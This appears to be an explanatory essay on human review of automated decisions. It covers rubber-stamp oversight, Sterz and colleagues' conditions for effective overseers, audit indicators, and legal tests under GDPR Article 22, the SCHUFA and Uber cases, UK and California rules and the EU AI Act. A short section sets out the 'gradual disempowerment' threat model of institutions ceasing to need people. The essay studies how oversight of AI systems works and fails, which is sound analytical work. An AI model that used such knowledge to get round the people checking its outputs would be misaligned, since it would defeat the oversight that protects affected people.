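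A larger experiment comes closer to testing the effect of a rubber stamp, because it marked human decisions with a signature, which a nominal reviewer can supply. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people in Germany official decisions about a refugee's transfer, a daycare place and a university application. The human version of each notice was signed, while the automated version had no signature and stated that the decision was entirely automated. Participants rated the signed notices as fairer on a seven-point scale, by roughly half a point when the authority gave no reasons or only general ones.

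Henning and Langenbach also varied the reasons given in the notices. Some explained the individual case, for example by telling a mother that none of her chosen daycare centres had a free place. Among these notices, the advantage of a signature fell to about 0.2 points. In the regression estimates, an automated notice that explained the cause of the decision scored about 0.6 points higher on perceived fairness than a signed notice with no reasons.

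Uninformative explanations also raised ratings. Adding only that the authority had followed "the applicable regulations" raised them by 0.39 points for human decisions and 0.30 for automated ones. For human decisions on university admission, participants rated this statement about as highly as an individual explanation. An organisation could therefore improve its ratings by having a person sign its decisions and adding an uninformative explanation.

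Human oversight doesn't always make automated decisions seem fairer. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, an experiment on loan applications, found that explanations and the possibility of contesting a decision improved perceptions of fairness, but found no evidence that human oversight did. The type of task may matter. In a 2018 American experiment by Lee, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people judged algorithms and humans similarly for mechanical tasks such as scheduling, but considered algorithms less fair for hiring and evaluating staff. Martin and Waldman, in *Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, found that a human in the loop added most to perceived legitimacy in important decisions, such as those about parole, policing and healthcare, even when significant errors were likely. But people were less forgiving of human mistakes than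 of the same mistakes by an algorithm.

These experiments mostly used imaginary cases, and someone who has actually lost a daycare place may care more about whether the person who signed the letter read her application. The results still make perceived fairness a poor test of oversight. They also support policy scholar Ben Green's concern, cited by Crootof and colleagues, that requiring human oversight can legitimise governments' use of faulty algorithms.

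### When the purposes conflict

Suppose the platform hires a third reviewer, Helen, to telephone everyone whose account the system proposes to close. She listens, explains the recommendation as well as she can, and then always closes the account. Her catch rate is zero, like Paul's. But she gives people a chance to speak to someone and feel heard, which *Proceduralizing Control and Discretion* treats as part of what human decision-making contributes to law. She is useful to them if she admits that she can't change the result and tells them how to appeal, but she is deceiving them if she lets them believe that a good argument will save their account.

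Ruth catches 15 of the 20 errors but never contacts anyone. An account holder whose closure she confirms receives one line stating that the account is closed. Her review is clearly substantive as a way of correcting errors. But she gives account holders no reasons and doesn't hear their side, so she does less than Helen in those respects.

The platform could ask each of them to do the other's job too, but that would take more time. If the system proposes 200 closures and each call lasts 15 minutes, Helen needs 50 hours. Ruth can check all 1,000 accounts in that time if she spends three minutes on each. If the platform can pay for only one of them, it has to choose between correcting up to 20 mistakes and giving 200 people a hearing. Training the reviewers better wouldn't settle which it should choose.

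Accountability can also interfere with correction. If the platform tries to make Ruth answerable for her decisions by disciplining her whenever one of her overrides turns out to be wrong, but blames the software for any mistake she confirms, her safest course is to confirm everything, as Paul does.

### Do institutions need human participation?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) suggests a purpose that concerns institutions more than individual decisions. It argues that economies and states have remained responsive to people partly because they need them. Governments rely on taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies rely on workers and customers. People can strike, resign or refuse an order, which gives them influence beyond their votes and purchases. As AI systems take over more of the work, institutions can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves, even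 if no AI system rebels. These losses of influence can also reinforce one another, for instance if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence legislation.

On this argument, a benefits office with 100 caseworkers has a safeguard against a minister's cruel orders, because some of the caseworkers may refuse, delay or tell a journalist. Replacing them with software and ten reviewers removes most of that safeguard, even if the decisions become more accurate. A law that requires the reviewers' signatures preserves some of it, but only if the reviewers are able and willing to refuse to sign. For this purpose, a reviewer is nominal if the institution could ignore her refusal.

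A serious reply is that people's security depends more on their rights than on their usefulness. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them because they vote and the law protects them. If elections, courts and property rights continue to function, people could live well under institutions that don't need their labour, perhaps with AI systems to represent their interests. Protecting those institutions directly would then make more sense than keeping thousands of people in review jobs as leverage.

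The comparison with pensioners is imperfect because pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work. Countries that live off oil revenue are a closer parallel, since their governments need less from taxpayers, and many are not very accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception that supports the reply, but it had a strong democracy before it found oil.

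## What does a reviewer need in order to change an outcome?

A reviewer who is present and conscientious may still be unable to correct a wrong output. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what else she needs. The team of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers takes the main objective of oversight to be reducing risk. They call an overseer effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

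- Causal power. She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access. She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- Self-control. She can choose any of the available actions and carry it through.
- Fitting intentions. She wants to reduce risks, with due regard for the interests of users and other people.

How much each condition requires depends on the job. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while the overseer of software that assesses university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the result. An overseer can lack self-control because she has hardly slept, or because watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Intentions matter because a racist who supervises admissions software could meet the other three conditions and still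 overturn high rankings of people of colour.

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as a combination of causal power, epistemic access and self-control. On this account, a driver who needs 10 seconds to regain control of a car isn't responsible for failing to prevent a crash that takes two seconds. Paul is fully responsible for the errors he lets through, because he could have read the files and chose not to.

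The definition is hard to test because, if an alert and willing reviewer with the power to change the outcome misses an error, one can always say she lacked "sufficient" knowledge of that case. Sterz and colleagues leave such terms vague on purpose, because different jobs need different amounts of knowledge and power. They report no experiment. Their conditions are more useful for finding out why an oversight arrangement fails than for predicting how many errors a reviewer will catch.

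### From conditions to working arrangements

An employer can't give reviewers self-control, so practical advice tends to concentrate on what an organisation can provide or inspect: authority, time, information, competence and independence. Even these often go unspecified. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and found that writers invoke human oversight without stating who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

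*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) gives more specific conditions for human review. The article concerns software security, but its conditions cover all five criteria and apply to other work. Each condition has an indicator that an auditor could check. Some indicators use seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real cases to test whether the reviewer catches them.

| Practical criterion | Condition it mainly supports | Indicator from Ghanem |
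|---|---|---|
| Authority | Causal power | How long it takes to halt the system in a drill |
| Time | Epistemic access | Median review time compared with the time available |
| Information | Epistemic access | Missing fields in decision records |
| Competence | Epistemic access | Catch rate on seeded errors without the system's help |
| Institutional independence | Fitting intentions | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest |
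| Independence of judgement | Epistemic access | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded before the system's output appears |

The practical list includes competence, which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave out of their conditions. They reason that a competent person knows what to do and can do it, so competence helps her meet the other conditions and isn't a separate one. An employer still has good reason to list it separately, since hiring and training reviewers are different tasks from giving them access to files. A reviewer who is less accurate than the system poses a harder problem, because she may have all the authority and information she needs and still overturn more right outputs than wrong ones.

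The practical list omits motivation and attention, so Paul could meet all five criteria and still confirm everything without reading it. Ghanem partly fills this gap with a separate condition for vigilance, which tends to decline when a system is nearly always right. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) connect motivation to job design, since people who find their work monotonous or detached from their expertise have less reason to do it diligently.

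### Authority that is costly to use

A reviewer's authority changes outcomes when a rejection stops or replaces the system's output. A reject button can remain on the screen even when pressing it has no effect. Sterz and colleagues call an apparent choice that makes no relevant difference a pseudo-option, and give the examples of a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the person's actions by default. An auditor can detect a pseudo-option by following a sample of rejected recommendations to see what happened to the people concerned. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so creates an illusion of human control.

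A reviewer may also be able to reject a recommendation but find it easier to accept. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining internal documents about the tool. According to its *Automating the hostile environment* (October 2024), officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. Privacy International fears that officials with backlogs and targets will accept recommendations because it is less work.

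According to the Home Office, as quoted by the ICO, IPIC only makes recommendations, a member of staff accepts or rejects each one, and there are no targets for acceptances or rejections. This is consistent with Privacy International's description, because officials may have no quota and still have to write more when they reject a recommendation. In a later complaint to the regulator, Privacy International quoted lawyers for affected migrants who said that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving any reasons. This is to be expected when the form doesn't ask for reasons, but an official who gives none may still have read the file. The evidence shows that the design favours acceptance, but not how often officials accept recommendations that they would otherwise have rejected.

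A simple calculation shows how such a design could change decisions. Suppose that Ruth considers a wrong confirmation and a wrong rejection equally harmful, with harm *s*, and that rejecting costs her an additional effort *c*. If she thinks that the recommendation is wrong with probability *p*, the expected cost of confirming it is *ps*, and the expected cost of rejecting it is (1 − *p*)*s* + *c*. She will reject only if

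*p* > 1/2 + *c*/(2*s*).

If rejecting a recommendation takes no more effort than confirming it, a reviewer rejects any that is more likely wrong than right. If she has to write an explanation to reject it, and finds that as unwelcome as 40% of the harm from a wrong decision, she has to be more than 70% sure the recommendation is wrong. She will still correct glaring errors, but she will confirm a recommendation she is 60% sure is wrong.

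In Sterz and colleagues' terms, requiring a written explanation for an override leaves the reviewer's causal power intact but damages her intentions. They note that a reviewer who expects to file a report may decide not to override if she thinks she has no good explanation. Asking for reasons is legitimate, since a record of why staff reject outputs can help developers find faults and can discourage careless overrides. But the requirement creates a bias when it applies to only one of the two answers, accepting or overriding. An auditor can easily check for this by counting the clicks, words, minutes and signatures that each answer takes.

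### Time that exists on average

Checking a recommendation takes longer than accepting it, because the reviewer has to find the evidence and compare it with a rule. If she runs out of time, she loses epistemic access first. In extreme cases she also loses causal power, for example when she has only a fraction of a second to override a system.

Faas and colleagues observed what people do when they can't check everything. In four workshops, they gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check the points an AI system had awarded to 82 exam answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as looking for the AI's typical weaknesses, concentrating on borderline grades, or picking tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. Picking the enjoyable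 tests may keep a reviewer motivated, but it leaves the difficult answers to the machine. The workshops were held to design better interfaces, so they provide evidence of how people cope with a shortage of time, but not of how many errors they miss.

Managers usually plan with averages, which can make review time look sufficient when it isn't. Suppose that Ruth needs three minutes to read an account properly, and that her manager expects 400 decisions in an eight-hour shift. She reads 150 accounts in seven and a half hours, then confirms the remaining 250 in the last half hour, at about seven seconds each. Her average is 72 seconds, which the manager may consider adequate for a routine check. The median, which Ghanem recommends as an indicator, would reveal the problem here because it is also about seven seconds. The full distribution of review times is better still, because it would show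 a large group of decisions made faster than anyone could read the file, even if most decisions took longer. Long review times are weaker evidence, because a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

### Explanations that persuade

A reviewer needs information that would look different if the recommendation were wrong. Ruth has this information when she can read the posts and payments behind a proposed closure. If the screen shows her only the word "close" and a risk score of 87, she can't tell a sound recommendation from an unsound one, however long she looks at it. Sterz and colleagues add that understanding a system's inputs can matter as much as understanding its outputs. Even a clear output won't help if the software read a customer's date of birth as a transaction amount.

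Many organisations try to meet this need by explaining the system's output, and Sterz and colleagues list explanations among the things that improve epistemic access. But experiments give reason to doubt that explanations help. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared people who received only an AI system's recommendations with people who also received explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, and didn't improve the joint performance of person and system.

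Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) studied a setting closer to a workplace in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a Harvard Business School working paper. Their 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 entries to a competition for global health projects. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from the language model GPT-4, and some received recommendations with a written rationale. Evaluators given a rationale followed the model 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, but the rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts. Subjective criteria have no agreed right answer, so the greater deference doesn't necessarily mean more errors.

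*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people used a language model to answer factual questions. Each question had a correct answer, so the researchers could tell deference from error. Explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, but people relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

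These results suggest that an explanation helps a reviewer when it gives her something to check, such as a source she can open or a faulty step in the reasoning that she can spot. A fluent paragraph that she can't check mainly gives her a reason to agree. She can also copy it into the box for reasons, which can make her review look better on record than it was. Ghanem's audit for missing fields wouldn't detect this, since every field would be full. A better sign of real review is whether the reviewer's notes ever contain a fact from the file that the system's explanation didn't mention.

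Sterz and colleagues also suggest that tools could help by choosing which outputs a person reviews, for instance by leaving out job applicants whom the software has obviously assessed fairly. The reviewer then has more time for each remaining case, but she can't correct errors in the cases she never sees. Ruth has the same problem when the platform sends her only the proposed closures.

### Two kinds of independence

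A reviewer has institutional independence if the people who pay, rate and promote her don't benefit when she agrees with the system. She has independence of judgement if she forms her view of the case without relying on the system's output. A reviewer can have one without the other. An outside auditor who starts every file by reading the software's summary has no stake in the result, but may see the case as the software presented it. An employee of the company that sells the software may have a strong interest in its success but still decide each case before looking at the output.

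Institutional independence matters because it affects what a reviewer intends to do. Sterz and colleagues describe a human resources manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also watch for unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people whom the software ranks lower, she has to act against her main job. Such a conflict can persist even when the reviewer sits in a separate compliance department, since her bonus may still depend on how quickly the queue moves. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that effective oversight depends on the institution's willingness to accept the negative consequences of an override. Inspecting reporting lines, as Ghanem proposes, is therefore only a start. It is more revealing to check how the people who overrode the system most often were treated at their next appraisal.

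Whether a reviewer can judge independently depends on what she knows. A judge who sees a high risk score before considering the defendant's case is more likely to conclude that the risk is high, because the score anchors her judgement and draws her attention to facts that fit it. She may still feel entirely independent. In a 2023 experiment cited by Ghanem, Perry and colleagues found that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

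A reviewer who relies on the same data as the automated system can miss errors in that data. Privacy International reports that the Home Office had listed thousands of people with incorrect names, photographs or immigration status. If a recommendation is based on one of these faulty records, an official who checks it against the same record will see no error.

Ghanem expresses independence of judgement mathematically, using a model that engineers developed for software failures. Let *b*(*x*) be the probability that the system makes an error in case *x*, and *t*(*x*) the probability that the reviewer misses that error. If their failures are independent once the case is fixed, the share of all cases in which an error escapes both is

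E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*).

The first term is the average error rate multiplied by the average miss rate. The covariance is positive if the reviewer tends to miss errors in the cases where the system tends to make them. Ghanem proposes to estimate the effect by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the system's own errors by the reviewer's miss rate on independently seeded errors. A ratio of 1 indicates independence.

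Suppose that Ruth misses a quarter of the seeded errors. If the system makes 20 errors in 1,000 accounts, we would expect her to miss 5 of them. If she misses 15, her miss rate on the system's own errors is 75%, and the ratio of the two rates is 3. A platform that judged her review by the seeded errors would greatly overestimate how many of the system's errors she catches.

A high ratio doesn't prove that the system influenced her, since some accounts are difficult for both software and people. To separate influence from difficulty, one would have to compare reviewers who see the system's verdict before judging with reviewers who see it afterwards, on the same cases. Ghanem hypothesizes that the ratio would be higher for those who see it first, but has no new data. In everyday work, the warning sign is that there is no record of what the reviewer thought before the recommendation appeared,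 because nobody can then tell whether the reviewer agreed with the system or copied it.

### Removing one condition at a time

The account platform provides a test of whether a reviewer needs all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. Ruth meets all four and catches 15 of the 20 errors.

Suppose first that the platform takes away her causal power. She still reads every file and rejects the same 15 recommendations, but a program restores them overnight. Every account ends up as the system proposed, as it would have under Paul.

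If the platform instead restores her power to reject recommendations but hides the posts and payments, she has no basis for choosing which ones to reject. If she rejects 50 at random out of caution, she will on average correct one error and overturn 49 sound recommendations. Her review would then change many outcomes without being substantive.

Exhaustion would reduce her self-control more gradually. She might read the first 400 accounts carefully and then become too tired to take in what she reads. If the errors are spread evenly, 8 fall among those 400 accounts. She catches 6 at her usual rate, and the remaining 600 account holders get only nominal review.

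Paul is an example of a reviewer who has the files, the time and the button but lacks fitting intentions. A reviewer could do worse than Paul if fraudsters bribed her to keep their accounts open, because she would overturn sound recommendations on purpose. The platform would then be safer with no reviewer.

The conditions can't compensate for one another because correcting an error takes several steps. The reviewer has to pay attention, recognise the error and decide to reject the recommendation, and her rejection has to take effect. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, she corrects 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66%, of the errors, which is about 13 of the 20. If better information let her recognise every error she attends to, the figure would rise to about 73%. But if her rejections never take effect, she corrects none of the errors, however good her information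 or training. An organisation that spends its whole budget on explanations may therefore be improving a step that wasn't the main problem.

There are two objections to calling all four conditions necessary. The first concerns intentions. A reviewer who doesn't care about account holders, but receives a bonus for every genuine error she finds, might catch as many errors as Ruth. Sterz and colleagues could reply that she does intend to find errors, whatever her reason. The condition is plausible if that intention is enough, but requiring good character as well would be too strong. The bonus has to be limited to correct overrides, because a bonus for every override would give her a reason to reject sound recommendations.

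The other objection is that one person doesn't have to meet every condition. A clerk who can't reject recommendations can still save an account by referring it to a supervisor who can. Gaube and colleagues expressly allow for several people to share oversight. The arrangement as a whole must therefore meet all four conditions to correct errors reliably. However, each referral adds a step that can fail. If the supervisor confirms whatever the system recommended without reading the clerk's note, the clerk's knowledge has no effect on the outcome.

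## How does the law tell a decision from a rubber stamp?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A court applying Article 22 may therefore have to determine whether a human reviewer considered the case or merely approved the system's output.

### What depends on the word "solely"

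Suppose two traders earn their living through the account platform, and the system proposes closing both their accounts. Ruth reviews one proposal, Paul reviews the other, and each approves the closure. The traders receive identical letters but have different rights. Ruth made the first decision herself, so Article 22 doesn't cover it, although the rest of the GDPR does. Paul contributed nothing to the second decision, so it counts as solely automated.

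In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which the person affected doesn't have to invoke. The platform may close the second trader's account automatically only if this is necessary for its contract with her, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or she has explicitly consented. When the platform relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. She can also demand meaningful information about the logic involved.

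An organisation avoids all these duties if its reviewer's involvement is real, which creates the gap that Wagner warned about. The European authorities tried to close this gap in their 2017 guidelines. Under these guidelines, an organisation can't escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", as the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) notes in its consultation draft *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025).

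Oversight is more than a token gesture only if the person carrying it out has the authority and competence to change the decision. That person should also consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. Paul has the authority to reject a recommendation and may be competent, but he fails this test because he considers no data.

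The guidelines leave much open. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concedes that nobody has fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful, and quotes two legal scholars who say the few existing court decisions help little. The GDPR doesn't define "decision" either, and the CJEU's leading case was about what the word covers.

### SCHUFA and the decision before the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates scores predicting how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified only as OQ after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to delete some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

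In December 2023, the CJEU rejected that argument, under which Article 22 could have applied only to the bank. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

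The CJEU reasoned that the word "decision" in Article 22 is broad enough to include the result of a calculation, that SCHUFA produced that result automatically, and that the result affected OQ significantly because of what banks did with it. It added that a narrower reading would leave people unprotected, because OQ couldn't have obtained an explanation from SCHUFA, which would not have been the decision-maker, or from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the score works. Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies, and the German court doubted that Germany's existing law on scoring was a valid exception.

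The judgment partly resolves the question Binns and Veale raised about multi-stage profiling, since an early stage can now count as the decision even if someone else acts later. According to a document published by the Dutch parliament, the Staten-Generaal, the judgment covers cases in which a human takes the final decision. A lender can't protect a scoring company from Article 22 merely by having an employee sign the refusal.

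As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores. It did not examine how bank employees worked, and the description doesn't explain why lenders refused loans. Suppose Ruth's platform buys fraud scores from an outside company and closes 196 of the 200 accounts with bad scores. The platform appears to draw strongly on the scores, but Ruth might have read all 200 files and agreed 196 times because the scores were accurate. SCHUFA's approach is useful when an outside score effectively settles the decision, but it doesn't test whether a particular reviewer used her own judgement.

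### Uber's risk team

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with that question on 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, Uber argued that software applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two employees on an operational risk team then made the decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to look at facts beyond the software's signal before they confirmed or ruled out fraud.

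In 2021, the lower court had accepted that humans made the decisions because the drivers hadn't contested Uber's description of the risk team. EU Law Analysis (2021), a legal blog, explains that Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven.

On appeal, the court no longer took the description for granted and concluded that drivers 1, 2 and 4 had been subject to solely automated decisions. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose author advised the drivers' lawyer on some aspects of the case, quotes the court's view that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber said its team in Kraków had investigated each case manually. But the court had no examples of, or figures on, drivers whom the team had contacted after a temporary block and whose cases it had then decided based on a conversation. The court also saw no evidence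 that Uber had given these three drivers a chance to tell their side.

Driver 3 lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court considered enough to make actual human intervention plausible. The software, team and protocols were the same for all four drivers, so the difference was what someone had done in the individual case.

This is good evidence that courts can look past an organisation's procedures, but weaker evidence about how the risk team worked. The court found that Uber had not shown real involvement, not that the employees never read the files. An employee could study a driver's trips for an hour without telephoning him. An interview doesn't prove much either. Helen telephones every account holder and then always closes the account. She could produce 200 records of conversations, none of which changed an outcome.

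The court decided two linked cases on the same day, one of them against Ola, another ride-hailing company. WageIndicator reports that the Ola drivers wanted to know about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how the company allocated journeys. Both companies argued that explaining their systems would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court found it disproportionate to refuse to explain them on these grounds, given the harm that unexplained dismissals and penalties did to drivers. Uber then failed to comply with the ruling against it, and Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records a penalty of €584,000 that October.

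### The fine of August 2026

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* traces the case to complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Dutch authority handled because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The authority found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had automatically and temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, and that Uber has since ended both violations.

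The fine concerned the absence of human involvement, not its quality. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked with the Dutch authority, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The 2023 judgment, by contrast, concerned a team that Uber said had reviewed each case. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, goes too far in arguing that the fine turns the Dutch authority's guidance on meaningful intervention into enforcement, because the authority didn't have to decide how much involvement would have been enough.

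Uber strongly disagreed with the decision and called the fine disproportionate, according to a spokesperson quoted in Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber said that its policies include human reviews and a way to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. But The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone, which suggests that it once did. Uber also said that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. The authority hasn't published a total for the automated suspensions.

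Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. The €825 million fine reflects Uber's size as well as its conduct. PPC Land calculates that it equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4%. The fine also covers the failure to inform drivers, and the published summary doesn't divide the total between the two violations, so it's unclear how much Uber was fined for leaving out a reviewer.

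### The newer tests

The Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025, after a public consultation. Its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), describes the guidance as practical help with questions about people, technology and design, process, and governance. It also warns that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. Some respondents had asked whether the guidance would be binding or advisory, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* (2025). The guidance doesn't change Article 22, but it shows what the authority is likely to ask an organisation.

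The consultation draft says a reviewer should be able to consider facts that the software misses. Software may flag a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in later than his colleagues, while a reviewer can see that he had a dentist's appointment. A misplaced comma can make a payment look like fraud, and an address field may be empty because the person's address is protected. If a reviewer can't consider such facts, their involvement may not be meaningful, and the decision could still count as solely automated. The draft also says that more human discretion isn't always better, because reviewers have biases of their own.

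Formal authority isn't enough either. Under the draft, reviewers should have the authority to overrule the algorithm and should use it when there is reason to, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions* (2025). Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recognises that workplace practice can prevent reviewers from using that authority. It gives the example of an intermediary that assesses insurance claims and tells its reviewers not to decide for the policyholder too often. Reviewers can still approve any single claim, but the instruction limits how many they can approve overall.

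**The United Kingdom.** The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 introduced new wording, in force since February 2026. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, but ministers can make regulations that settle this for particular kinds of case. The ICO published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026.

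The British threshold also has different consequences, because the Act allows most significant automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health information. An employer therefore gains less by pretending that a human decided, since it can usually automate the decision openly if it informs people and lets them contest the result. It can still avoid providing those safeguards if its human review passes as meaningful. The rules may change again, since Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator in September 2026.

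The EU might also weaken its threshold. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that the text would let an organisation automate a decision even where a human could have made it. Uber's suspensions might have required a different analysis under such a rule.

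California's privacy regulations define automated decision-making technology as technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. By 1 January 2027, businesses that already use it for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, must give notice, explain decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

These duties don't apply if a human is sufficiently involved. Under the regulations, the reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse that output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. This is more precise than the British wording, although a business still has to judge how much analysis is enough. In September 2026 California also enacted SB 947, which deals with employers' use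 of automated systems in decisions about their workers.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human oversight one of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, so having it doesn't release an organisation from the rules. Under Article 14(2), as quoted in the Dutch draft, oversight must aim "to prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". Providers must design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

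These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The GDPR already applies, so an employer that uses recruitment software has to consider Article 22 now.

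### Powers and conduct

The table compares what each test expressly requires, using the practical criteria for effective review set out earlier. A test that doesn't mention a criterion may still cover it through a general word such as "meaningful" or "effective".

| Test | Authority | Time | Information | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European guidelines on Article 22 | Can change the decision | Not mentioned | Considers all relevant data | Competent to change the decision | Not mentioned |
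| Dutch guidance | Can overrule the algorithm in practice | Covers timing and workload | Can look beyond the algorithm's data | Training and understanding of AI | Warns of automation bias and of the organisation's own interests |
| UK Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| California privacy rules | Can make or change the decision | Not mentioned | Analyses the output and other relevant information | Can interpret and use the output | Not mentioned |
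| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Can disregard or reverse the output and stop the system | Not mentioned | Can understand the system's limits and interpret its output | Competence and training | Awareness of automation bias |

Most of the tests don't require that reviewers have enough time, although without it they can do little with the other four conditions. A court could still treat a seven-second review as meaningless, but it would have to infer this from the general wording. Most of the tests also omit institutional independence. An employer could pay reviewers by how quickly they clear cases without breaching any express condition in the table except the Dutch warning about organisational interests.

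Some of these tests concern what a reviewer can do, and others what she does. Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly of the first kind, because it requires providers to enable overseers to understand and override a system. Paul could satisfy nearly all of it without opening a file. One exception requires actual checking. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

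California's regulations set requirements for both the reviewer's powers and the reviewer's conduct. Paul has the authority to change decisions and may know how to interpret the output, but he doesn't analyse anything, so his employer would have to treat the platform's system as automated. The European guidelines lead to the same result. The British phrase "meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" also appears to concern conduct, since a person who could have intervened but ignored the case was hardly involved.

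Dutch guidance covers both reviewers' conduct and their powers, with more attention to powers. In the consultation draft's first set of questions, an organisation has to ask itself whether reviewers include all relevant information in their assessment. Most of the other questions are about whether reviewers can obtain more data, correct errors or go against the algorithm. An organisation can answer those before reviews begin, but it has to look at completed reviews to answer the question about conduct.

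A test needs to cover both conduct and authority. Ruth would pass any test of conduct even if a program reversed her rejections overnight, and only a test of authority would reveal that problem.

### Do these rules reward paperwork?

Critics can object that an organisation may satisfy these tests on paper without changing its decisions. The platform could give Paul a training certificate, written authority and a protocol that requires him to read every file, and he would still confirm everything. The platform would then have documents to show an inspector, which is the kind of false legitimacy that concerns Ben Green.

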